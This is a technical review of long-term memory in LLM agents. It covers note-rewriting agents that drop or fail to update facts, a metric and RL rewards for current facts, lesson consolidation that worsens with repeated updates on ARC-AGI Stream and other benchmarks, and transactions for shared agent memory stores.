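MemGPT keeps two databases outside the window that the model can search, one containing every message and the other containing text that the model saves. When the window is about 70% full, MemGPT inserts a warning so that the model can save important information. When the window is full, MemGPT removes the oldest messages from the queue and updates the summary, but the model can still find those messages by searching.

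On questions about details from five earlier chats, GPT-4 scored 92.5% with MemGPT and 32.1% with only a summary of the chats. Packer and colleagues wrote questions that could be answered only from the old messages, so the result is evidence that search helps but little evidence of how well the model edits its working context. MemGPT's successor, Letta, still keeps blocks like this one permanently in the context window, according to *Context Cartography* (2026), and reorganises its stored memory in the background.

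### Choosing what to keep

Suppose Dana's notes can have at most 80 characters. They read "Lives in Lisbon. Allergic to peanuts. Gym by the river on Tuesdays.", which takes up 67. Adding "Moved to Oslo for a museum job." would make 99, so the model has to rewrite them:

| New notes | Characters | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Oslo. Works at a museum. Allergic to peanuts. | 54 | None |
| Lives in Oslo. Works at a museum. Gym by the river on Tuesdays. | 63 | The allergy is missing and the gym is out of date |
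| Lives in Lisbon. Works at a museum. Allergic to peanuts. | 56 | The city is out of date |

The model has to choose what to keep before it knows what Dana will ask. If the notes are the agent's only memory, the next rewrite starts from them, so once the allergy is left out, it stays out until Dana mentions it again. If each rewrite keeps a fact with probability $p$, independently of the others, the fact survives $n$ rewrites with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.98$ and 47 rewrites, this is about 39%.

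### The test with 78 updated facts

Patel took the test questions from *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark used for many of Mem0's and Zep's scores. It has 500 questions, each with its own history of chats between a user and an assistant. In the 78 "knowledge-update" questions, the user mentions a fact in one session and a change to it in a later one. Users mention facts in passing, for example by asking for help with car insurance instead of announcing a new car. The standard histories contain about 115,000 tokens of mostly unrelated chats, and a short version contains only the sessions needed for the answer.

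Patel had first tried artificial conversations with plain updates, but leading models answered every question correctly when they could read the whole history. LongMemEval's indirect updates were harder. The agent in the experiment works like this:

1. It reads one session and rewrites its notes, which can have up to 300 characters (about 50 words).
2. It never sees that session again.
3. After the last session, it gets the question and answers from the notes alone.

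For comparison, the same model answered with all the sessions in its prompt. This first test used the short histories, with about two sessions per question.

| Model | Full conversation | Notes only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82% | 63% | 19 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% | 27 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% | 15 points |

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since GPT-5.4 answered 13 questions correctly with the full conversation but not with the notes, and only one with the notes but not with the full conversation. Patel concludes that a stronger model doesn't close the gap, and that accuracy improves far more slowly with notes than with the full conversation. The first claim is true of these three models, but the second is inconsistent with the table, where accuracy rose from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4 by 14 points with notes and by 10 with the full conversation.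 Newer models may narrow the gap further.

Patel attributes most of the errors to facts that the agent dropped or failed to overwrite, but doesn't count the two kinds separately. Both published examples are dropped facts. In one, an agent said the user hadn't mentioned trying any Korean restaurants, when the correct answer was four. In the other, GPT-5.4 was asked where Rachel had moved and found no information about her in its notes. An agent could also drop facts that never changed. The experiment has no comparison on such facts, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from updating and how much from compressing a conversation into 50 words.

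### Longer conversations and larger notes

Patel then tested GPT-4.1-mini on 25 of the questions with the standard histories, which have about 48 sessions instead of two.

| Sessions | Size of the notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 | 300 characters | 68% |
| About 48 | 300 characters | 28% |
| About 48 | About 7,150 characters | 28% |

The 40-point drop is large enough to be convincing even with 25 questions. The added sessions were unrelated chats, so the facts didn't change more often. The agent failed because it had more to read and more rewrites to make.

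The evidence that larger notes don't help is weaker. They corrected four answers and spoiled four others. With only 25 questions, that result is compatible, by a rough calculation, with a true effect anywhere from a 22-point loss to a 22-point gain. The notes also grew only in proportion to the conversation, so the agent still had about 150 characters per session. Patel never tried a higher limit, such as 1,000.

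The long test also doesn't compare the agent with a model that reads the full history. Rasmussen and colleagues included such a comparison when they tested Zep, and GPT-4o-mini answered 76.9% of the update questions after reading the full standard histories. The model and grading were different, but the gap between that score and 28% suggests that the agent lost most of the facts while taking notes.

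MemGPT could still have found these facts, because it keeps every message searchable. Patel left out search to measure the notes alone. *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2026) describes a memory with search that scored 88.9% on LongMemEval's update questions. When a memory with search fails, the evidence it needed was usually retrievable. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 memory configurations and found that, in failures, the evidence had been retrievable ten times as often as it had been missing.

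Rewriting less often may help too. *AtomMem* (2026) compares two rules for updating the same set of extracted facts. The first rewrote a fact whenever new information changed or extended it, resulting in 959 rewrites. The second changed a fact only when new information contradicted it, resulting in 301 updates and better scores on every measure.

Patel wrote *Supersede* alone and, according to Austin Startups' *Vedant Patel*, is the founder and chief executive of Vrin. Vrin sells search over company data, so it could benefit from evidence that notes without search are unreliable. Patel has published the code, data and trained model, so others can repeat the tests.

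### When to keep the whole history

If the full conversation gives better answers, the simplest way to provide memory is to put all of it in the prompt. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compared this with Mem0 on three benchmarks. For Mem0, the smaller GPT-5-nano extracted the facts and GPT-5-mini answered the questions.

| Benchmark | Mem0 | GPT-5-mini, full history | GPT-OSS-120B, full history |
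|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | 49.0% | 82.4% | 48.2% |
| LoCoMo | 57.7% | 92.9% | 81.7% |
| PersonaMem v2 | 62.5% | 69.8% | 60.5% |

In one LongMemEval question, the user first attends yoga classes twice a week and later three times. Mem0 missed the update and answered "twice", while GPT-5-mini read the whole history and answered correctly. The gap was smaller on PersonaMem v2, which asks about stable habits and preferences. The benefit of a full history also depends on the model reading it. GPT-OSS-120B with the full history did no better on LongMemEval than Mem0. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), on tasks that needed several facts, agents with a clean full transcript still failed to use up to half of them.

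The cost depends on how often the user comes back. For a history of about 100,000 tokens, Mem0 cost 4.4 cents to build and 0.13 cents per question. Reading the full history cost 2.65 cents for the first question and 0.36 cents for each later one, because providers charge 90% less for text that they have recently processed and still hold in a cache. Mem0 becomes cheaper when the number of questions $N$ satisfies

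$$4.4 + 0.13N < 2.65 + 0.36(N-1)$$

This happens at the tenth question. But if Dana asks one question a day, the provider may clear the cache between questions. Every question would then cost 2.65 cents, and Mem0 would be cheaper from the second question on. These figures leave out the cost of adding new conversations to Mem0's store.

The full history is therefore the better choice for a short relationship, or when a wrong answer costs much more than a few cents. But it eventually outgrows the context window. At LongMemEval's rate of about 2,500 tokens per session, a million-token window holds around 400 sessions, or a little over a year of daily chats. An agent that works all day would fill it much sooner. Accuracy can fall well before the window is full. In 2024, GPT-4o answered 87.0% of LongMemEval's questions correctly when given only the relevant sessions, but 60.6% when given the standard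 histories.

### A score that counts outdated facts

Patel's remedy is to train the model to keep its notes current, which requires a reward for doing so. The idea comes from FAMA (Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy), a metric that Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, introduced with Memora, a benchmark of simulated conversations that last up to three months. Each question has a list of $N_p$ facts that the answer must include and a list of $N_f$ outdated facts that it must leave out. If $P$ is the share of required facts that appear in the answer and $A$ is the share of outdated facts that don't, then

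$$\text{FAMA} = \max\left(0,\; P - \frac{N_f}{N_p+N_f}\,(1-A)\right)$$

Suppose Dana asks for a summary of her profile. The answer must mention Oslo and the peanut allergy and leave out Lisbon. If it includes all three, $P = 1$ and $A = 0$, so it scores $1 - 1/3 \approx 0.67$. A metric that checks only for required facts would give this answer full marks. An empty answer scores zero, so an agent can't score well by saying nothing.

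The penalty shrinks as the number of required facts grows. With nine required facts and one outdated one, repeating the outdated fact lowers the score by only 0.1, even if that fact is a cancelled prescription. *SLICE-Mem* (2026), which also uses FAMA, sets $P$ to zero if no facts are required, so any answer to a question that only tests forgetting scores zero.

FAMA changed the ranking of the memory systems in Memora. Over a month of conversations, MemoryOS included more of the required facts than Nemori (112.8 points against 105.4, out of 300). After FAMA's penalty, Nemori led 90.0 to 84.4. The average penalty for the six memory systems grew from 18.2 points for a week of conversations to 29.5 for three months.

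### Training a model to keep notes

Patel turned this idea into a reward for reinforcement learning:

$$r = r_{\text{cur}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{stale}}$$

Here $r_{\text{cur}}$ is 1 if the answer contains the current value and 0 otherwise, $r_{\text{stale}}$ is −1 if it contains an outdated one, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A program checks both by matching text. The reported training used only $r_{\text{cur}}$, so "Chicago or Atlanta" would earn the full reward when the current value is Atlanta. Adding the penalty would lower the reward for that answer, but also for the accurate answer "You moved from Chicago to Atlanta".

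The training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), has the model attempt the same task several times. It then makes the better attempts more likely, using each attempt's reward $r_i$ relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets $A_i \approx 1.7$ and each failure gets −0.6. If all eight succeed, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

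Patel trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on artificial conversations with six to eight sessions. The average reward rose from 0.66 to 0.97, and training stopped after 175 steps because nearly every attempt was succeeding. On the 78 LongMemEval questions, accuracy rose from 9.0% (7 correct) to 16.7% (13 correct), with all the improvement coming after step 100. This was a single run, and a gain of six questions could partly reflect chance or better-written notes in general. GPT-4.1-mini scored 57.7% with the same notes and grading, without this training.

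Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-R1*, trained a model to manage a searchable store by choosing among Mem0's four operations. They rewarded it when a second model answered correctly from the resulting store. When a user adopted a dog named Buddy and later another named Scout, the untrained model deleted the entry about Buddy, while the trained one recorded both dogs. Training used only 152 questions. On LongMemEval's update questions, it raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 59.0% to 65.4%, or about five more correct answers.

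*Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) explains why longer histories make this kind of training harder. Suppose one attempt loses Dana's allergy in the second session and then makes a perfect edit in the fifth. The whole attempt still gets a low reward, so training discourages the good edit. Memory-R2 also reruns single sessions several times from the same saved store, so that differences in reward come from the edits in that session. This raised its LoCoMo score, measured by word overlap with the correct answers, from 46.6 to 49.7.

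Starting with short conversations mattered much more. Memory-R2 trains on eight sessions, then 16, then 32. When Yan, Bahloul and colleagues trained on 32 sessions from the start, the score rose to 47 and then fell to 27, and 72% of the facts needed for the answers were missing from the store. When the number of sessions increased gradually, Qwen2.5-3B, the model Patel trained, improved from 10.3 to 46.8, although a much larger model wrote the answers.

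Both projects trained on LoCoMo, which has no category for facts that change. Memory-R2 instructs the model to delete a record only if it is false, "not merely outdated". The large gains therefore show that a model can learn to keep the facts it will need, but not that it has learned to tell which are still true.

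## ARC-AGI Stream: lessons that get worse as they are rewritten

The agent in *Supersede* lost facts about its users as it rewrote its notes. Agents also store lessons about how to do tasks, so they don't have to work out the same method twice, and they rewrite these lessons as they gain experience. On the ARC-AGI Stream puzzles, repeated rewriting left GPT-5.4 with lessons that were worse than no memory, even though they came from correct solutions.

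Suppose Dana's agent files her expense claims with the museum:

| Claim | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 300 kroner | Submitted it directly | Paid |
| Train, 400 kroner | Submitted it directly | Paid |
| Hotel, 2,400 kroner | Submitted it directly | Rejected, then paid after the manager approved it |

These three records are raw episodes. From them, a model might write the lesson "Submit claims under 500 kroner directly. For larger ones, get the manager's approval first." The lesson is quicker to read than the episodes, but the 500-kroner limit is a guess, because the episodes show only that the limit is between 400 and 2,400 kroner. If a later rewrite shortens the lesson to "Submit claims directly", the next hotel claim will fail.

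### Three systems that store lessons

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, built a memory (AWM) for agents that use websites. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded. If it did, a model extracts workflows from the run. A workflow is a short sequence of steps with the details replaced by placeholders. For example, "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}", so the workflow for finding a product works for any product. The agent can also build on earlier workflows. After learning to find a place on a map by name, it added a few steps to get the place's zip code.

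GPT-4 with AWM completed 35.5% of the 812 web tasks in the WebArena benchmark, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier system without hand-written instructions for the sites. On the map site, most of the improvement came within the first 40 tasks.

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) keeps all its lessons in one document, which the model rewrites after every problem. The prompt for each new problem includes the whole document. The model never sees the correct answers when it rewrites the document, so it has to judge for itself which methods worked.

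The approach can work very well. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of these puzzles without the cheatsheet and 99% with the best version of it. GPT-4o improved because it stored a short Python program that tries every combination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without code and improved only from 12% to 14%.

Rewriting the whole document each time is risky, however. Suzgun and colleagues saw the model write phrases such as "Previous content [...] preserved" instead of copying the old lessons, which were then missing from the next version.

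Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, found a more extreme case when they ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps such as email. After 60 steps, the memory document had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the document in only 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any memory.

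Their own system, ACE, prevents this by storing lessons as a list of separate items. Each item has an identifier and counts of how often it helped or misled the agent. A model reviews each attempt at a task and proposes new items. Ordinary code then adds them to the list and removes near-duplicates. No step rewrites the whole list. On AppWorld's standard tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the model, ACE scored 76.2%, compared with 67.3% for a version that rewrote everything.

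ACE still depends on feedback. In AppWorld, the agent can see whether its code ran. In a test of labelling terms in financial reports, ACE had neither the correct answers nor any other reliable signal, and it scored 67.3%, below the 70.7% the model scored without memory. Adding items one by one protects old lessons from deletion but doesn't stop the system from storing wrong ones.

### One pass compared with repeated updates

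*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a slower decline that is harder to notice than a collapse from 18,282 tokens to 122, because the memory still looks reasonable. The paper uses several agent benchmarks, including a new one called ARC-AGI Stream.

ARC-AGI puzzles show pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In ARC-AGI Stream, a program generates the puzzles by combining one of six ways to select shapes (such as the largest ones, or those inside a frame) with one of seven changes (such as recolouring or moving them). The model writes a Python function that carries out the rule. Because a program made the puzzles, the researchers have a correct solution for each one and know its type, which lets them tell when a lesson mixes up two types.

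They compared two ways of turning the same solutions into lessons:

- **One pass:** the model reads all the solutions together and writes the lessons once.
- **Streaming:** the solutions arrive one at a time or in small batches, and the model updates the lessons after each.

The main test used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model received the correct solutions, wrote lessons from them, and then tried the same puzzles again. It solved only 10 of the 19 (52.6%) after ten rounds of streaming updates, but 18 when the lessons were written in one pass. Poor source material can't explain the drop, because every solution was correct and came from a puzzle in the test.

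That was a single run. Zhang, Lin and colleagues then repeated the test ten times, and the averages were 70.0% for one pass and 55.8% for streaming. They also ran a wider set of 33 puzzles ten times:

| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved in at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after one round | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

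The repeats confirm that streaming does harm, but they suggest that the first result exaggerates it. GPT-5.4 had just solved the 19 puzzles, and it would probably have missed some of them on another try even without memory. The 33 puzzles have a milder version of this problem, since the researchers chose them by how often the model solved them without memory. The fall from 55.1% to 38.5% between the first round and the tenth does not depend on that choice, so it is the most reliable evidence that repeated updates made the lessons worse.

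Other benchmarks show the same pattern. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent with AWM succeeded in 64% of tasks after learning from 8 examples, but in only 20% after 128, the same rate as with no memory. On ALFWorld, a text-based game about household chores, agents scored 17 to 38 points lower when their memory was updated in a stream than when it was built in one pass.

### Agents in charge of their own memory

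Zhang, Lin and colleagues also let agents manage their own memory, in case a fixed update procedure was too crude. They used OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, which could inspect, revise and delete anything it had stored. They tested it with four models on 50 puzzles at various points over 400 steps.

| Model | No memory | Highest score | Step of highest score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
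| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 32 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 64 | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 64 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 128 | 18% |

All four models improved at first and then declined, and only Claude Sonnet 5 ended with a better score than it had without memory. Some decline from the highest score is likely by chance, because the researchers picked that score after the fact. GPT-5.5 peaked only one puzzle above its score without memory. But GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each lost 11 puzzles out of 50, which is hard to attribute to chance.

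Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that a more capable model moves the peak but doesn't prevent the decline. Their test of seven memory systems, including Mem0, LangMem, AWM and ACE, gives some reason to be more optimistic. Every system declined from its peak in at least one setting, but most declines were smaller with Claude Sonnet 5 than with the weaker GPT-5.4-mini. On AppWorld, ACE fell 10 points with Sonnet 5 and 50 with GPT-5.4-mini. Labs have since released stronger models, which may consolidate memory even better.

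Prompt length doesn't seem to be the main cause of the lower accuracy here, although long prompts can reduce accuracy. When the researchers lengthened prompts from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000 by adding unrelated puzzles, accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points. This test doesn't measure how much the first 99,000 tokens affected accuracy.

Part of the harm comes from how heavily the model relies on its lessons. Instructions found by an automated search raised the accuracy of a model with damaged lessons from 47.9% to 66.3%. They told the model to treat a stored strategy "only as a tentative hint" and to ignore it if it conflicted with the model's own reasoning.

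### Which part of an update does the damage

To find out what goes wrong during an update, Zhang, Lin and colleagues limited what GPT-5.4 could see and do. The model processed 400 solved puzzles one at a time and was then tested on new ones. Without memory, it scored 38.6%.

| What happens at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model can rewrite old lessons | 43.2% |
| The model sees the old lessons but can only add new ones | 50.0% |
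| The model sees the old lessons and can add or delete | 64.0% |
| The model can only add lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| The system keeps the raw solutions and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

The paper calls rewriting in place the most damaging step, but the table doesn't clearly support this. Preventing rewrites raised accuracy by 6.8 points, about as much as the first row's score typically varied between runs. Hiding the old lessons raised it by another 20 points. A mistake in an early lesson can influence every lesson the model writes while looking at it, and this may do more harm than the edits themselves. Allowing deletion raised accuracy by 14 points, which suggests many stored lessons were harmful.

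Hiding the old lessons isn't practical, because the model can't avoid repeating lessons it can't see. With batches of eight, it wrote nearly five times as many lessons and eventually filled the context window. Hiding the lessons also didn't improve accuracy at that batch size. After 200 puzzles, accuracy was 56% with the old lessons hidden and 58% with them visible.

The raw solutions also had the advantage of containing working code. When the researchers stored the solutions as descriptions in words, accuracy was 70.4%, almost the same as with the best lessons. Dana's agent would similarly benefit from keeping a form it filled in correctly, since a description may leave out a field.

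### How lessons go wrong

Zhang, Lin and colleagues identify three causes.

**Wrong grouping.** A lesson makes sense only if the episodes behind it are of the same kind. Suppose requests to borrow objects from the museum's collection also go to Dana's manager. A model might combine them with the expense claims into one lesson about "requests", although the rules are different. In ARC-AGI Stream, when the model had to write lessons after every eight puzzles, it often merged puzzles of different types. It could tell the types apart, because when it was allowed to keep raw episodes, it eventually collected examples of all six. But this took 71 steps and 568 puzzles, and a model that must write lessons at every step has to start long before then.

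Rewriting tends to remove the conditions on when a lesson applies, such as the 500-kroner limit. The agent then applies the shorter lesson to tasks it was never meant for. In ALFWorld, lessons about putting an object somewhere misled the agent when it had to clean the object first. In ScienceWorld, a simulated school laboratory, agents did 15 tasks in a row. Those that combined the lessons from all the tasks scored a total of 203 points less than those that started a new memory for each task, and they accumulated overgeneralised lessons at about five times the rate.

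**Overfitting** can happen when all the episodes are very similar, so that a lesson includes details that don't matter. Dana's agent might conclude from the taxi and the train that the museum pays only for transport. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues repeatedly gave a model puzzles of one type, it could still solve exact repeats but failed on simple variations. One ScienceWorld memory recorded that the bathroom can be the right place to leave an object after measuring it in the living room, which is little use in a house with a different layout.

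A single bad lesson can hurt an agent's performance. In WebShop, one stored workflow led the agent to keep clicking "Next" through the search results instead of buying a product. Removing the workflow raised the success rate.

### How this differs from catastrophic forgetting

The decline resembles catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses its ability to do old tasks when it trains on new ones. But the network's weights never change here, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues argue that the cause is different too.

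Catastrophic forgetting normally follows a change of task, but GPT-5.4 got worse while working repeatedly on the same puzzles. The usual remedy for forgetting is to mix old tasks with new ones, but in the memory experiments, mixing different task types in one batch made the lessons worse because the model merged types that should have stayed separate. The damaged memories also contained false statements and confident instructions that had never been correct, whereas forgetting only removes what was learned.

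They also point out that the same solutions gave better lessons in one pass than in a stream. This argument is weaker, because neural networks also usually learn better from all the data together than from one task after another. In one of their own tests, a single change of task overwrote part of what the agent had learned, so the two problems can occur together.

The distinction affects the choice of remedy. Showing the model old episodes again helps only if it then writes accurate lessons from them. An agent can also keep the episodes and stop writing lessons, which a network can't do.

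### Raw episodes as a baseline

If lessons are useful, an agent that has them should do better than one that reads the episodes they were drawn from. Zhang, Lin and colleagues made this comparison on ALFWorld with GPT-5.4-mini, repeating it four times. Each episode was a summary of a single run, and no model had merged or rewritten these summaries.

| Memory | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 51.6% |
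| All past runs | 91.1% |
| 16 of the past runs | 76.8% |
| ACE | 75.3% |
| AWM | 69.1% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 57.1% |

Even 16 past runs did slightly better than the best of the three lesson systems. But on AppWorld with Claude Haiku 4.5, ACE scored 74%, while different selections of past runs scored between 59% and 70%. Past runs are still a simple alternative, so a developer who adds a consolidation step should check that it beats them.

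In ARC-AGI Stream, the researchers also let the model choose how to manage its memory. It had one store for raw episodes and one for lessons, and at each step it could keep an episode, delete a record, or consolidate episodes into a lesson. It soon filled the episode store and wrote few lessons. This usually worked better than requiring it to consolidate at every step and discard the episodes. Nearly all of the benefit came from the episodes. When the model could read only its lessons, it did no better than with no memory, and when the researchers turned off consolidation, it did as well or better.

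In another set of ten-run tests, letting the model choose when to consolidate gave better results than compulsory consolidation when updates came after every puzzle (49.0% against 43.2%). It did worse with batches of eight (39.8% against 47.8%) and slightly worse with batches of 32 (55.4% against 59.0%).

Earlier results from Dynamic Cheatsheet seem to conflict with this, but the attempts it stored included the model's own wrong answers, unmarked, while the episodes in the main ARC-AGI Stream tests were correct solutions. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 50.0% with its cheatsheet and 26.7% with all its previous attempts in the prompt. With just the three most similar attempts, it scored 43.3%, only two problems fewer than with the cheatsheet.

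### Agents copy the mistakes in their records

Raw episodes accurately record what an agent did, including any mistakes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent tends to copy what it retrieves. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, whether or not the stored output was correct. If the agent copies a mistake and then stores the new run, it passes the mistake on.

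A simplified calculation shows how this can build up. Suppose an agent reads one past run before each task. It succeeds 90% of the time if that run was correct and 30% of the time if it was wrong. If a share $c$ of the stored runs is correct, the agent's success rate is

$$0.9c + 0.3(1-c)$$

The agent stores every run, so $c$ gradually moves towards the agent's own success rate. The two are equal when $c = 0.75$. If the agent starts with only correct examples, its success rate will therefore fall from 90% to 75%. If it would succeed 80% of the time without memory, it ends up doing worse with memory than without it. If it stored only correct runs, its success rate would stay at 90%.

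Xiong and colleagues tested different storage rules on three agents, all using GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a computer network. Each began with 100 to 180 examples.

| What the agent adds to its memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
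| Runs that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that match the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every run was worse than storing nothing new in all three cases, though the difference was tiny for network attacks. Storing only correct runs was the best rule each time, but an agent in real use rarely has the correct answers to check against. Storing only the runs that a language model approved helped a lot with hospital records but made results worse in driving.

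The same researchers also deleted records that had led to poor results. If $m$ tasks have retrieved a record and $u_j$ is the quality of the result on task $j$, the system deletes the record once $m$ is large enough and

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} u_j \le \beta$$

where $\beta$ is a threshold. With correct answers available to measure quality, this raised the hospital agent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7%. Also removing records that the agent seldom retrieved cut the store from 1,012 records to 248 and kept accuracy at 42.9%. When a language model judged the quality instead, deletion lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%. A poor judge can delete good records as easily as it can admit bad ones.

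Deleting a bad lesson may not be enough either. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) points out that the agent may already have followed it. If Dana's agent submits five hotel claims because of the lesson "Submit claims directly", the records of those five runs stay in the store after the lesson is deleted. A model that studies them later could write the same lesson again. In most of the cases examined, lessons with a harmful ancestor were more likely to be harmful themselves, although the study can't show that the ancestor caused this.

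The proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores the agent's past runs and their results, but not lessons. For a new task, the agent either reads similar runs directly or has a model write guidance from them, depending on what worked for similar tasks before. It discards the guidance when the task is over. Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, Anti-Persistence had an average success rate of 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for stored runs alone and 49.0% for stored lessons.

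In all four direct comparisons, saving the guidance for later tasks did worse than discarding it, by 3.3 to 28 points. So the lessons can be useful, at least for the task that prompted them, and most of the risk comes from reusing them on other tasks. The design that discards guidance also has a weakness, since it still keeps runs that bad guidance may have influenced.

### What consolidation would need

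Raw episodes can't accumulate forever, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues acknowledge. In their padding tests, 1,200 solved puzzles took up about 733,000 tokens, so a million-token context window would hold roughly 1,600. An agent can search a larger store instead of reading all of it, but then it faces the problems of retrieval again. The survey *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) warns that a system that only writes and retrieves gradually becomes "a store of historical noise". A store of lessons can grow more slowly. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) notes that AWM's store grows with the variety of workflows, not the number of runs.

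Episodes also leave the agent to work out the general method each time, and it may fail. In the Game of 24, GPT-4o solved 6% of the puzzles when it saw its three most similar past attempts, compared with 99% when it had a stored program. Correct lessons helped in a small test by Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, where an agent completed 23% of 30 AppWorld tasks without lessons, 40% with correct ones and 20% with wrong ones.

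Zhang, Lin and colleagues therefore recommend gated consolidation, in which the system keeps the episodes and writes a lesson only when certain conditions hold. The simplest condition is having enough episodes to compare. In ARC-AGI Stream, accuracy was 59.0% when compulsory updates came after every 32 puzzles and 43.2% when they came after every puzzle. Consolidating on a schedule, as some commercial assistants do, has the same advantage. But waiting for more episodes is not enough, because 59.0% is well below the 76.6% for raw solutions.

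The system could also check each rewrite before accepting it. In *TRUSTMEM* (2026), a language model compares the old memory, the new evidence and the proposed rewrite. It checks that the rewrite includes the important new information, doesn't drop old information without a reason, and adds nothing the evidence doesn't support. The check for dropped information should catch the rewrite that removes Dana's 500-kroner limit. The check for support might also flag the limit as a guess.

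*Use and Disuse* (2026) instead allows repeated rewriting within limits. It instructs the model to retell past events in less and less detail, but never to shorten the knowledge it has extracted from them. The model can still merge identical items and revise items based on later information. These rules protect the conditions in a lesson only if the model follows them, and they also preserve any lesson that was wrong from the start.

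A stricter condition is that a lesson must improve results on tasks that the model didn't use to write it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes SkillOpt, a system that accepts changes to a skill only after such a test. This would catch overfitted lessons, which seem to work on the episodes they were written from. Having a model judge the lessons is a poor substitute for this test. When Wang, Panaganti and Zhou had GPT-5.5 screen lessons for WebShop, the success rate of an agent that relied on stored lessons rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%, so a lesson that helps one agent can hurt another.

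*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* also presents WikiTrace, which links each lesson to its evidence. Before applying "Submit claims directly" to another hotel bill, Dana's agent could use the link to look up the hotel claim and see that the museum had rejected the first attempt.

All of these checks work best when results are clear. The museum either pays or rejects each claim, so the agent can test a lesson about claims on the next few it files. If the agent writes letters to the museum's donors, it may never find out which letters worked, and a lesson about how to write them would rest on a model's judgment.

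## Memory transactions: undoing bad writes and keeping shared memory consistent

When several agents share a memory store, one of them may act on a bad record before anyone has checked it. Two agents can also each write a true statement and together leave the store wrong. Database engineers have long used transactions to prevent such clashes, and several 2026 systems apply them to agent memory. Transactions can keep a store consistent, but they don't verify that its contents are true.

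### Lost updates and half-finished changes

Suppose a meal planner and a health assistant share one record of Dana's allergies. Dana tells the meal planner about a hazelnut allergy and the health assistant about a shellfish allergy.

| Time | Meal planner | Health assistant | Record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Reads the record | Reads the record | Version 1: peanuts |
| 10:01 | Writes "peanuts, hazelnuts" | | Version 2: peanuts, hazelnuts |
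| 10:02 | | Writes "peanuts, shellfish" | Version 3: peanuts, shellfish |

The health assistant worked from the copy it had read at 10:00, so it erased the hazelnuts. This is a lost update, and it produces no error message.

A crash can do similar damage with only one agent. Recording Dana's move takes two writes, one to retire the Lisbon record and one to add Oslo. If the program crashes between them, the store has no current city for Dana.

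A transaction is a group of reads and writes that the store treats as a single change. Atomicity means either all of its writes take effect or none do, so a crash can't leave Dana without a city. Isolation means transactions running at the same time don't interfere with each other. Under the strictest isolation, the result is the same as if they had run one after another, so Dana's record would list all three allergies. Rollback cancels a transaction's writes and restores the earlier state.

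In *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), four agents wrote to one shared entry at the same time and silently overwrote each other in all 20 trials. In a larger experiment, letting the last write win preserved 10 of every 40 contributions, while S-Bus preserved all 40. Each write to S-Bus must include the version of the record that the agent read, and the server rejects the write if the record has changed since. At 10:02, the server would reject the health assistant's write, and the assistant would reread the list and add shellfish. S-Bus also rejects a write if any other record that the agent read has changed.

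Preserving every contribution can make a shared text less consistent. When several agents wrote to the same text with S-Bus, all the results contradicted themselves. Without S-Bus, 85.6% did, because overwriting had removed some of the contradictions.

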